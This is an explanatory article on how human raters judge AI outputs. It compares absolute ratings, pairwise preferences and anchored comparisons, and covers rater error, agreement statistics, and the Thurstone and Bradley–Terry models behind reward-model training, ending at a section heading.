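# Reference exemplars and comparative judgment in human feedback on AI outputs

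## What are raters asked to do, and what makes their labels reliable?

Raters are people who judge the outputs of AI systems, such as answers, summaries, translations and synthetic speech. Developers use their judgments to train models and to compare finished ones. Developers need people because much of what makes an answer good, such as how clear it is and what it leaves out, has no automatic test.

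Raters often disagree, and one rater may label the same answer differently a week later. How often this happens depends partly on what raters are asked to do. They can score an answer on its own, choose the better of two, or compare an answer with examples whose quality is already established. Education researchers face the same choice when they mark school writing. Many of them assume that people judge consistently when they compare things but not when they judge each one alone. For example, people's guesses about the weight of one object vary, but they agree on which of two is heavier. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out this assumption in 1927, and Jones and Davies (2023) restate it in *Comparative judgement in education research*.

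### From a label to a trained model

Training on human feedback usually starts with a language model writing two or more answers to a prompt and a rater labeling them. Developers then use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and learns to give higher scores to answers that raters liked. This training often uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their scores. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model scores far more answers than the raters read, a labeling habit that raters share can affect answers none of them saw.

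Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for business use, describes how the company collected ratings of instruction-following and used them to train both the language model and the reward model. Cohere generated two answers to each prompt, and annotators gave each answer a discrete rating. The company then turned the ratings into pairs of a better and a worse answer, discarding ties. The reward model trained first on about 4 million lower-quality samples, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones, where the strength of human preferences helped to set the targets.

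Cohere used a longer task to compare finished models. The annotator sees one prompt and two answers in random order, scores each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and may mark common failures. The annotator then picks one of five options, from "Completion A is much better" through a tie to "Completion B is much better", and can prefer one answer even after giving both a 4. A tie counts as half a win. Cohere found that counting the strength of a preference did not change how the models ranked, though the five options helped annotators feel confident in their choices. About 65 people contributed to a typical run of 800 prompts.

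### Four ways to put the question

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old could understand. Answer A says in three sentences that sunlight is a mix of colours, that air scatters blue light more than red, and that blue light therefore reaches the eye from all over the sky. Answer B is three paragraphs long. It is correct and more complete, but it uses "wavelength" without explaining it.

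With an absolute rating, the rater reads one answer on its own and gives it a score. The score records the answer's level of quality, so it can be compared with the score of any other answer in the dataset, even one to a different prompt. But small differences are lost when two answers of slightly different quality both get a 4, and each rater decides what a 4 means.

To give a pairwise preference, a rater reads two answers and picks the one they prefer. The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not how good either one was, so two excellent answers can produce the same label as two terrible ones. In a procedure known as comparative judgment, researchers collect many of these choices from several raters and fit a statistical model to turn them into scores.

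An anchored comparison adds a third text, the anchor, whose place on the quality scale experts have fixed in advance. For example, if the anchor is a merely acceptable explanation of why the sky is blue, a rater might judge answer A better than the anchor and answer B about equal to it. The labels record each answer's quality relative to a known standard, and different raters can judge A and B on different days. If both answers are better than the anchor, the labels don't distinguish between them unless raters also record how much better each one is.

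In benchmark rating, raters compare a text with several anchors at different levels and give it a number. In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) gave raters of primary-school texts five sample texts at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, each with notes on its strong and weak points. Raters could choose any number between or beyond them. One text might get 112 and another 104, which shows both which is better and how good each one is. However, someone has to build the scale first, and raters have to keep five texts in mind. They also still have to rely on their own judgment to get from "between these two anchors" to "112".

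### Where the errors come from

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower, or higher, than other raters across the board. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, measured it in 15 trained raters who had scored news summaries, most of them machine-written, from 1 to 7. Most raters sat near the average, but three were consistently lenient and three mostly harsh. If a harsh rater happens to get more of one model's outputs, that model looks worse than it is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected for this with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

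log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a summary receives score k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the severity of the rater, and τ_k that rater's own threshold for score k. The model T5 ranked first on raw averages, but two models trained on human feedback ranked above it after the correction. The new ranking calls for some caution because many summaries had only one rater, and because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted each summariser separately when they could not estimate a joint model.

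The thresholds also capture raters' habit of using only part of the scale. Some raters stay in the middle and others go to the ends. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators began with a 1–5 scale, but over 85% of their ratings were 1 or 5, so the scale gave little more information than a yes-or-no question would.

Raters' standards also change over time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two annotators gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which suggests that they had begun to click without thinking. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within one minute of each other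 and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. This difference is hard to interpret because the early batches were also the ones labelled close together, and annotators working at the same time may have conferred.

The order of texts also affects ratings within a single sitting. Bouwer and colleagues describe a well-known effect in which an average text scores higher after a run of poor texts than after a run of good ones. An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) similarly noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective.

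Raters may also apply different criteria. One rater thinks first of the ten-year-old and prefers answer A, while another values completeness and prefers B. Better instructions can reduce these differences, though Bouwer and colleagues cite studies in which raters still interpreted the same written criteria differently.

Carelessness is easiest to see when the right answer is known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who sorted small photographs into ten classes. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 annotators' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their session. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images before their accuracy collapsed. That person failed four of ten attention checks, but others whose accuracy declined more gently passed theirs.

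Annotators can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of paired chatbot answers with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and found that verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of them, underspecified prompts in about a fifth, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

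### What a comparison cancels

A little algebra shows which of these errors a format can remove. Write the impression that an answer makes on a rater as

x = q + s + d + e

where q is the quality that raters share a view of, s the rater's severity at that moment, d the rater's personal liking for this particular answer, and e a random slip. An absolute rating reports x, squeezed onto the scale. A pairwise preference reports only whether x_A − x_B is positive. The same s sits in both impressions, so it drops out, and slow drift drops out with it if the rater reads both answers together. The personal term d stays. So does e, and it now enters twice: if the slips are independent, the difference carries double the random variance of one impression. A comparison therefore gains most where severity varies a lot and slips are small.

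| Source of error | Absolute rating | Pairwise preference | Anchored comparison | Benchmark rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | stays | removed | removed | reduced |
| Use of part of the scale | stays | removed | removed | reduced |
| Drift and order effects | stay | drift in severity removed | reduced | reduced |
| Different criteria | stay | stay | reduced if notes explain the anchor | reduced if notes explain the anchors |
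| Carelessness | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Real disagreement | stays | stays | stays | stays |

In principle, the entries hold when raters only choose which answer is better. If raters can also say "slightly" or "much" better, or call a tie, their personal habits in using the scale affect the labels again, because people draw those lines in different places. Side-by-side display also creates a new order effect. Raters lean towards whichever answer comes first, so Cohere shuffles the answers. Benchmark rating still has some of the old problems, and the scores that Bouwer and colleagues collected with it bunched towards the middle.

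No format can make a bored rater attentive, so researchers have to identify careless raters afterwards. Jones and Davies describe a misfit statistic that rises when a rater's choices repeatedly contradict the scores fitted to all raters' choices. It also flags attentive raters with unusual views, so a high value is a reason to check the rater's work but doesn't prove carelessness.

### Measuring agreement

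Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters give the same items the same labels or order. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater gives an item the same label when seeing it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had first rated it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but if individual raters often change their minds on close calls, we can hardly expect different raters to agree on them.

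Percentage agreement, the share of items that get identical labels, is simple to interpret but easily inflated. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's data, two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, largely because most raters gave 7s. Weighted kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones, was only 0.50.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters:

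α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The researcher decides how to measure disagreement. Any difference between categories counts fully, while the disagreement between two interval scores is the squared distance between them.

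The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. One version treats differences in severity as error, and another, the consistency version, ignores them. Kendall's W looks only at rankings. For m raters and n items,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of squared deviations of the items' rank totals from their mean. Identical rankings give 1. Researchers often compute W before they merge rankings, as in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), where it served to check that four annotators agreed well enough for a consensus ranking.

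For comparative judgment, where raters don't score items individually, Jones and Davies recommend split-halves reliability. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two groups, fits scores to each group's judgments, and correlates the two sets of scores. The researcher repeats this process about 100 times and takes the median correlation. Many studies instead report scale separation reliability, which they estimate from the fitted scores and their standard errors.

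These coefficients can give very different verdicts on the same data. Let two raters score five answers from 1 to 7.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater one | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rater two | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The two raters never give the same score, so percentage agreement is zero. Alpha for categories is −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Alpha for interval scores is much higher, at 0.80, because the squared difference between the two scores for each answer is 1, the average squared difference across the whole pool is 5, and 1 − 1/5 is 0.80. The ICC is 0.83 if the difference in severity counts as error and 1 if it does not. The rank totals are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so S is 40 and W is 480/480, or 1. If rater two were harsher by two points instead of one, interval alpha would drop to 0.40 while W stayed at 1.

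Which figure matters depends on how the labels are used. If one rater scores both answers to a prompt and the developer keeps only which answer scored higher, as Cohere did with its training data, a constant difference in severity between raters doesn't affect the order. But it can reverse the order if different raters score the two answers.

### Averaging over raters

A noisy label becomes steadier when several raters supply it. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

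R(k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.40, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging six gives 0.80. Each additional rater then adds less, and ten give 0.87. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) applied this reasoning to a benchmark of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. One person's ratings had an ICC of 0.59. The average of all 13 had an ICC of 0.95, which matches the formula's prediction to two decimals. When Wong and Paritosh repeated the exercise twice with new raters, the two sets of averages agreed at an alpha of 0.94.

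Researchers who publish averaged labels but report the reliability of a single rater understate how reliable their data are, while reporting the reliability of the average overstates it when a reward model trains on single labels. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures. The number of raters needed also depends on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for dependable significance tests with many common metrics.

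### Why coefficients from different formats do not compare

A difference in agreement between two datasets doesn't by itself show whether ratings or preferences are more reliable. Of the two datasets Zhang and colleagues use, HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, has a weighted kappa of 0.389, while MultiPref, whose annotators chose between answers, has a weighted kappa of 0.268. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators, and any of those could account for the gap.

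Agreement measures have different baselines, even when the raters and items are the same. Two raters who guess at random agree half the time on a forced choice between two answers and a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. Kendall's W averages 0.20, not zero, for five random rankings. Coefficients also rise with the spread in answer quality, so raters of any skill will get a high alpha on a pool that mixes excellent and very poor answers, and low agreement on pairs of nearly equal ones.

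A fair test of ratings against preferences uses the same raters and items for both and scores the results on the same measure. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, ran such a test with 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts per category rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs of them, on each of five aesthetic dimensions. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings into one ranking and the same expert's preferences into another, then computed W for both formats. It averaged 0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for preferences. This comparison favoured preferences, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one rating. Zhao and colleagues report that preferences still scored higher when they equalised the number of judgments.

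### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if they are consistent, and valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure. In classical test theory, the correlation between a label and the true quality cannot exceed the square root of the label's reliability, so labels with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate with quality at 0.70 at most. High reliability does not guarantee validity, and even labels with a reliability of 0.95 may not measure the intended quality.

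Averaging labels across raters cancels only the errors that the raters do not share. If every rater mistakes length for thoroughness, the longer answer wins every time, the reliability coefficients are all high, and the reward model learns to favour length. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish make the general point that even consistent raters are inaccurate when their judgments do not reflect the quality being measured.

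Validity is harder to check because there is seldom a true score to compare with. Bouwer and colleagues tested convergent validity by correlating the scores from two methods to see whether they seem to measure the same thing. A high correlation is encouraging, but two methods can share a bias, just as two raters can. Where people really disagree, pressure for consistency may even make labels less valid. For example, if a guideline told every rater to prefer the shorter answer, they would agree on the blue sky question, but their labels would measure length.

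## How do choices between pairs become scores?

A single preference for answer A over answer B doesn't show how much better A is. When many raters compare the same pair, the share who choose A gives some idea, since a 95–5 split suggests a larger gap than a 55–45 split. Turning these shares into scores requires a theory of why people don't all make the same choice every time.

### Thurstone's law

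The usual theory comes from Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone considered why a person who compares the same two things repeatedly does not always pick the same one, and concluded that the impression a thing makes on an observer varies. For example, a handwriting sample may look slightly better on one occasion than on the next.

For two answers, A and B, the law works like this. Impressions of A's quality vary around a most common value, S_A, which is A's score. Their standard deviation, σ_A, is large for an ambiguous answer that strikes people very differently on different occasions. A rater who compares A with B has one impression of each, a and b, and chooses A if a − b is positive and B if it is negative. If both impressions follow a normal distribution, so does their difference. Its mean is S_A − S_B, and the share of choices that go to A depends on how many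 standard deviations that mean lies above zero. This gives the general formula:

S_A − S_B = z · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that matches the observed share (0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75%, 1.28 for 90%). The square root is the standard deviation of the difference, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. This correlation is positive if a rater's generous mood makes both answers seem better than usual, and negative if a good answer makes the other look worse.

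If every pair has its own r, the formula has too many unknowns to estimate, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In Case I, one observer judges each pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs. This case needs at least five items, which yield ten observed shares for nine unknowns. Case II uses a group instead of one observer. Case III assumes that r is zero, Case IV that the standard deviations are similar, and Case V that they are equal.

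Case V therefore assumes all of the following:

- Each answer has one position on a single scale of quality.
- The group's impressions of an answer follow a normal distribution around that position.
- The standard deviation is the same for every answer.
- The two impressions in a comparison are uncorrelated.
- The rater always picks the answer that makes the better impression, and there are no ties.

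If the common standard deviation is the unit of measurement, the square root becomes √2 and the formula simplifies to S_A − S_B = 1.414z. If people choose A 75% of the time, z is 0.674 and the gap between the scores is 1.414 × 0.674, or about 0.95 standard deviations.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and wanted researchers to test whether the standard deviations were equal before assuming so. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which this assumption fails. The spread of impressions is one and a half times as large for specimen B as for A, and one and a half times as large again for C. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, so Case V makes the two gaps equal, but the gap between B and C is actually one and a half times the gap between A and B. The assumption about r is less dangerous, because a correlation that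 is the same for every pair multiplies all gaps by the same factor, √(1 − r), and so changes only the unit.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which is easier to compute. If v_A and v_B are the scores,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

so the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in scores. A 75% preference means odds of 3 to 1, and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. The difference from Thurstone's 0.95 is mostly one of units, like that between miles and kilometres, though the two scales drift apart when preferences are nearly unanimous.

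| Share preferring A | Gap in Case V (standard deviations) | Gap in Bradley–Terry (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 |

A third answer lets us test the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Each gap is 1.10 in log-odds, so the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% of raters will prefer A to C. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91%.

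Real shares rarely imply gaps that add up exactly. Suppose raters compare each pair of three answers 20 times. A beats B 15 times, A beats C 15 times, and B beats C 12 times. Taken separately, these results imply score gaps of 1.10, 1.10 and 0.41. No three scores can produce all three gaps, because the gap between A and C would have to be 1.10 + 0.41 = 1.51. Maximum likelihood estimation gives the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores at which each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number, here 30 for A, 17 for B and 13 for C.

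Jones and Davies describe the usual procedure for finding them. It works with strengths, π = e^v, and repeats one step:

new π_i = W_i / Σ_j [N_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

W_i is the number of wins for answer i, and N_ij is the number of times raters compared it with answer j. If all strengths start at 1, the first round gives 1.50 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.65 for C, and the second gives 1.68, 0.78 and 0.57. After more rounds, the ratios between the strengths stop changing. Taking logarithms and centring them on zero gives scores of 0.74 for A, −0.22 for B and −0.51 for C. These scores predict that A beats B 72% of the time, A beats C 78% and B beats C 57%. The observed rates were 75%, 75% and 60%, and no set of scores in this model can match all three exactly.

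Jones and Davies also give a standard error for each score, 1/√Σp(1 − p), where the sum runs over an answer's comparisons and p is its chance of winning each one. The standard error is about 0.34 for B and 0.35 for C. Their scores differ by only 0.29, so it is still unclear which is better after 20 direct comparisons. Comparisons between closely matched answers reduce the standard error most, because an even pair adds 0.25 to the sum and a 95–5 pair adds less than 0.05. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, it would have no finite score, because a higher score would always fit the results better.

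### From choices to a reward model

A reward model uses the same equation but computes the scores from the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the standard version, in which a neural network gives a reward r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x, and these rewards take the place of the Bradley–Terry scores. If the rater preferred answer w to answer l, the model gives that label a probability of

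1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, w) − r(x, l)))

Assuming the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, so the training loss for N pairs is

L = (1/N) Σ ln(1 + e^−(r(x, w) − r(x, l)))

When the two rewards are equal, the loss on a pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.29 if the preferred answer's reward is 1.10 higher than the other's and rises to 1.39 if it is 1.10 lower. If three-quarters of raters prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.10 higher than B's.

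In the example with three answers, each answer had its own score and appeared in 40 comparisons. A network can learn from pairs with one label each because similar pairs affect the same parameters.

### Why the scores have no common zero

Adding 5 to all three scores in the example changes none of the predicted shares. Preferences determine only the differences between scores, so researchers have to fix the zero by convention, usually by making the scores average zero. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) points out that even the differences can be estimated only if a chain of comparisons links the items. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the data cannot place A relative to C.

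Preference data for language models usually come from raters choosing between answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change the training loss. The network's rewards look comparable across prompts, but raters haven't made the comparisons that would test whether they are. This does little harm if the developer only wants the best answer to each prompt, but it is a problem if they want to discard every answer below a certain reward.

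An anchor can supply the missing zero. Suppose experts choose a barely acceptable answer to each prompt as its anchor and give it a score of 0. Raters prefer a new answer to the first prompt over its anchor 75% of the time, so it scores 1.10. They prefer a new answer to the second prompt over its anchor only 25% of the time, so it scores −1.10. The two new answers are now 2.20 apart, although nobody has compared them. This result depends on both anchors being equally good, because an error in an anchor shifts the scores of all the answers measured against it.

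Shah and colleagues proved that comparing every item with a single anchor is as efficient, apart from a constant factor, as comparing all possible pairs. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error is proportional to d²/n in both designs. If raters compare the items in a chain, each only with its neighbours, the error in the worst case grows at least as fast as d³/n. The constant factor can be large when the anchor is much better or worse than the other items, because comparisons with a predictable winner provide little information.

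### What agreement between raters means

Suppose raters split 75 to 25 on every pair. Two raters picked at random both choose the favourite with probability 0.75², or 0.5625, and both choose the other answer with probability 0.25², or 0.0625. They therefore agree 62.5% of the time, which is not far above the 50% expected from coin flips, even though neither has done anything wrong. They would agree 52% of the time on pairs with a 60–40 split and 90.5% of the time on pairs with a 95–5 split.

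Liu and colleagues add carelessness to this calculation. In their model an annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If p is the chance that an attentive annotator prefers the first answer, and p_e the chance that an expert does, then

P(annotator and expert agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½)

With p and p_e at 0.75 and η at 1, this again gives 62.5%. Careless annotators can reach the same rate on easier pairs. If attentive people would split 95 to 5, two annotators who each pay attention to only 56% of the pairs also agree 62.5% of the time. So low agreement may come from close pairs, careless annotators or both, and the rate alone can't show which. Careless labels also shrink the estimated gaps between scores. If η is 0.8, a true 75% preference shows up as 70%, and the estimated gap drops from 1.10 to 0.85.

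On close pairs, careful and careless annotators produce almost the same labels. Liu and colleagues estimated how many of an annotator's labels an expert would have to check to tell whether the annotator was careful or careless. For three of the four preference datasets, the estimate was between 100 and 500, even under optimistic assumptions. In the fourth, most pairs had a clear winner and far fewer checks were enough.

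They suggest showing annotators some pairs twice instead. This can also reveal why raters split 75–25 on a pair. Every rater may waver and pick A three times out of four, as in Thurstone's Case I, or three-quarters of raters may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Two different raters agree 62.5% of the time in both cases, but a wavering rater repeats a choice only 62.5% of the time, while a rater with a fixed opinion always does. Liu and colleagues assume that attentive annotators repeat themselves equally often on close and clear pairs. This is doubtful because the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their "slightly better" choices less often than their "much better" ones. A careful annotator with a hard batch could therefore be misclassified as careless.

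### When comparing beats scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argued that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting, so we cannot assume that their scores carry more information than their choices. The assumption would otherwise be reasonable, because two scores show which item is higher, while a choice does not reveal the scores. The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 crowd workers. Workers chosen at random gave a number for every item, and the others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher value. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices and counted the errors in both sets.

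The 2015 follow-up reports these results. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those two rows means disagreement between workers.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
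| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six tasks out of seven. The exception, judging taglines, is the task closest to rating the outputs of a language model. Some figures changed between the two papers. In the 2014 paper, the error for scored distances was 46%, and comparing produced slightly fewer errors than scoring on taglines, at 29% against 31%. Workers who compared gave one answer per pair of items, so finishing sooner does not mean that a single comparison is quicker than a single score.

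Comparing produces fewer errors per judgment, but a choice is a coarser measurement than a number, so Shah and colleagues worked out the error in the final scores. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ that of the noise in a comparison. With d items and n judgments spread evenly, the average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n for scoring. For comparing, it is proportional to dσ²/n times a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Because d and n enter both expressions in the same way, which format is better depends only on the noise and the spread of the items, not on how many judgments are collected.

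According to the 2015 paper, comparing has the lower worst-case error if σ_c² > b_u·σ², and scoring does if σ_c² < b_ℓ·σ², where b_u and b_ℓ are upper and lower bounds on the factor. The theory gives no answer when σ_c² is between b_ℓ·σ² and b_u·σ², and this range is very wide. Even when all items are nearly equal, the constants in the 2014 theorem guarantee a lower worst-case error for comparing only if σ_c² is more than 80 times σ², and for scoring only if σ_c² is less than 0.0002 times σ².

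When items are nearly equal and there are many judgments, a direct calculation gives a more precise threshold. A choice carries 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the difference with the same noise. The error per item is about 0.79dσ²/n, so comparing is more accurate if σ_c² is greater than 0.79σ². If V is the variance of the random noise in one impression and V_s is the variance of raters' severity, which a comparison cancels, then σ² is 2V for a comparison and σ_c² is V + V_s for a score. Comparing is therefore more accurate if V_s is greater than 0.57V. This assumes that a comparison and a score take equal effort. If effort depends on the number of answers read, a comparison takes as much effort as two scores, and V_s has to exceed 2.14V. The calculation also assumes that severity varies independently from score to score, as it does when each score comes from a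 different rater. If one rater scores all the answers with the same severity, that severity cancels out even without comparisons.

For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated final scores from five randomly chosen workers per format. Comparing recovered the order of the items better in all three, with a rank correlation with the truth of 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes. It also placed the items more accurately on the scale for distances and notes, while the two formats were about equally accurate for spelling mistakes. Shah and colleagues advise anyone choosing a format to try both on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

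### Are scores comparisons too?

In *Relativity in Human Judgment* (2025), Laming argues that every judgment is a comparison, whether or not the other item is in view. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which people hear one tone at a time and identify it from a known set. In a 1952 experiment with frequencies from 100 to 8,000 Hz, listeners made no mistakes with up to four tones. With more tones, their performance levelled off at the equivalent of identifying about five perfectly. Yet people who hear two tones together can distinguish about 2,000 steps in that range. In another experiment, people could identify about ten positions of a pointer between two marks on a dial. Laming suggests that each mark served as a reference for five of them.

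Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, turned a similar idea into a model in which a listener compares the current tone with the previous one, recalls the previous tone's correct label, and adjusts that label by the difference. The model reproduces the limit of about five tones and the way answers drift towards the preceding tone.

Researchers still dispute whether people work this way. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts people's choices but not how long they take to make them. They also found that accuracy rises after a large jump between tones, which the model seemed to miss. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model produces this rise with better parameter estimates, though the rise is smaller than the one people show. *Relative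 judgement is relatively difficult* reports two experiments as evidence against the model. Even the model's supporters accept that comparison with the last item is not enough by itself. Stewart and Matthews explain in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* that people need long-term knowledge of the categories when the items are unevenly spaced.

If Laming is right, a rater who scores an answer "on its own" is comparing it with something that isn't shown, perhaps the last answer or a remembered good one. Different raters use different references, and a visible anchor would give them all the same one. The dial experiment is weak evidence that two anchors could support finer distinctions than none. But people judge tones and texts differently, since tone judgments drift towards the previous item, while essay marks tend to move away from a run of earlier essays.

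Comparisons can still be inaccurate. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that researchers often quote Laming's claim about comparisons without its second half, which calls these judgments "little better than ordinal". They also report a concern that raters cannot take in two long essays at once and may end up judging each against an internal standard, which comparison is supposed to avoid. Comparing also doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, describe studies in which people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared pieces of mathematical work. Their choices were unreliable and agreed only modestly with those of mathematicians.

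### Where the model fails

Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model both predict how often raters will prefer one answer to another from the difference between the answers' scores on a single scale. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies a weaker requirement. If A is better than B, raters should prefer A to any third answer at least as often as they prefer B to it. Preferences of 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 95% for A over C meet this requirement. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three, because the first two imply 69% for the last pair. The weaker requirement allows such preferences, but it makes the best estimates much harder to compute.

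Quality with several dimensions can violate even this requirement. Take the two explanations of why the sky is blue, the short and simple A and the longer, more complete B, and add a copy of A with one spelling mistake. Perhaps 60% of raters prefer A to B and 58% prefer the copy to B. From this, Bradley–Terry predicts that 52% will prefer A to its copy, but in practice nearly everyone would. Thurstone's general formula can explain this because impressions of A and its copy rise and fall together. This puts r close to 1, so their difference hardly varies and even a tiny gap in quality decides almost every choice. Case V rules this out by setting r to zero for every pair.

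A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another third as B, C, A, and the rest as C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

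A group with opposing values can produce a misleading score even when its preferences don't form a circle. If 60% of raters always prefer the simple explanation and 40% always prefer the complete one, the fitted gap is 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater saw a slight difference in quality and chose the simple explanation 60% of the time. Thurstone excluded the first case by assuming that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". Raters may also share values but differ in how sharply they distinguish good from bad. If half of them choose A 90% of the time and the other half 60%, the pooled share is 75% and the gap is 1.10, although the average of the two groups' own gaps is 1.30. Models that estimate each rater's reliability can correct for this kind of difference, but a single quality score cannot represent two groups that want different things.

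Researchers can look for these failures by comparing the fitted shares with the observed ones, but they need at least three answers linked by comparisons. With only two answers to each prompt, they can't check for circles or test whether the gaps add up, because some gap in scores will always fit a single share.

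## Are pairwise preferences more reliable than absolute ratings of AI outputs?

In experiments on translations, captions and legal documents, pairwise preferences were mostly more reliable than absolute ratings, but the advantage ranged from almost nothing to very large. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, comparing had no clear advantage over scoring for advertising taglines, the task most like judging AI outputs.

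### The first direct test

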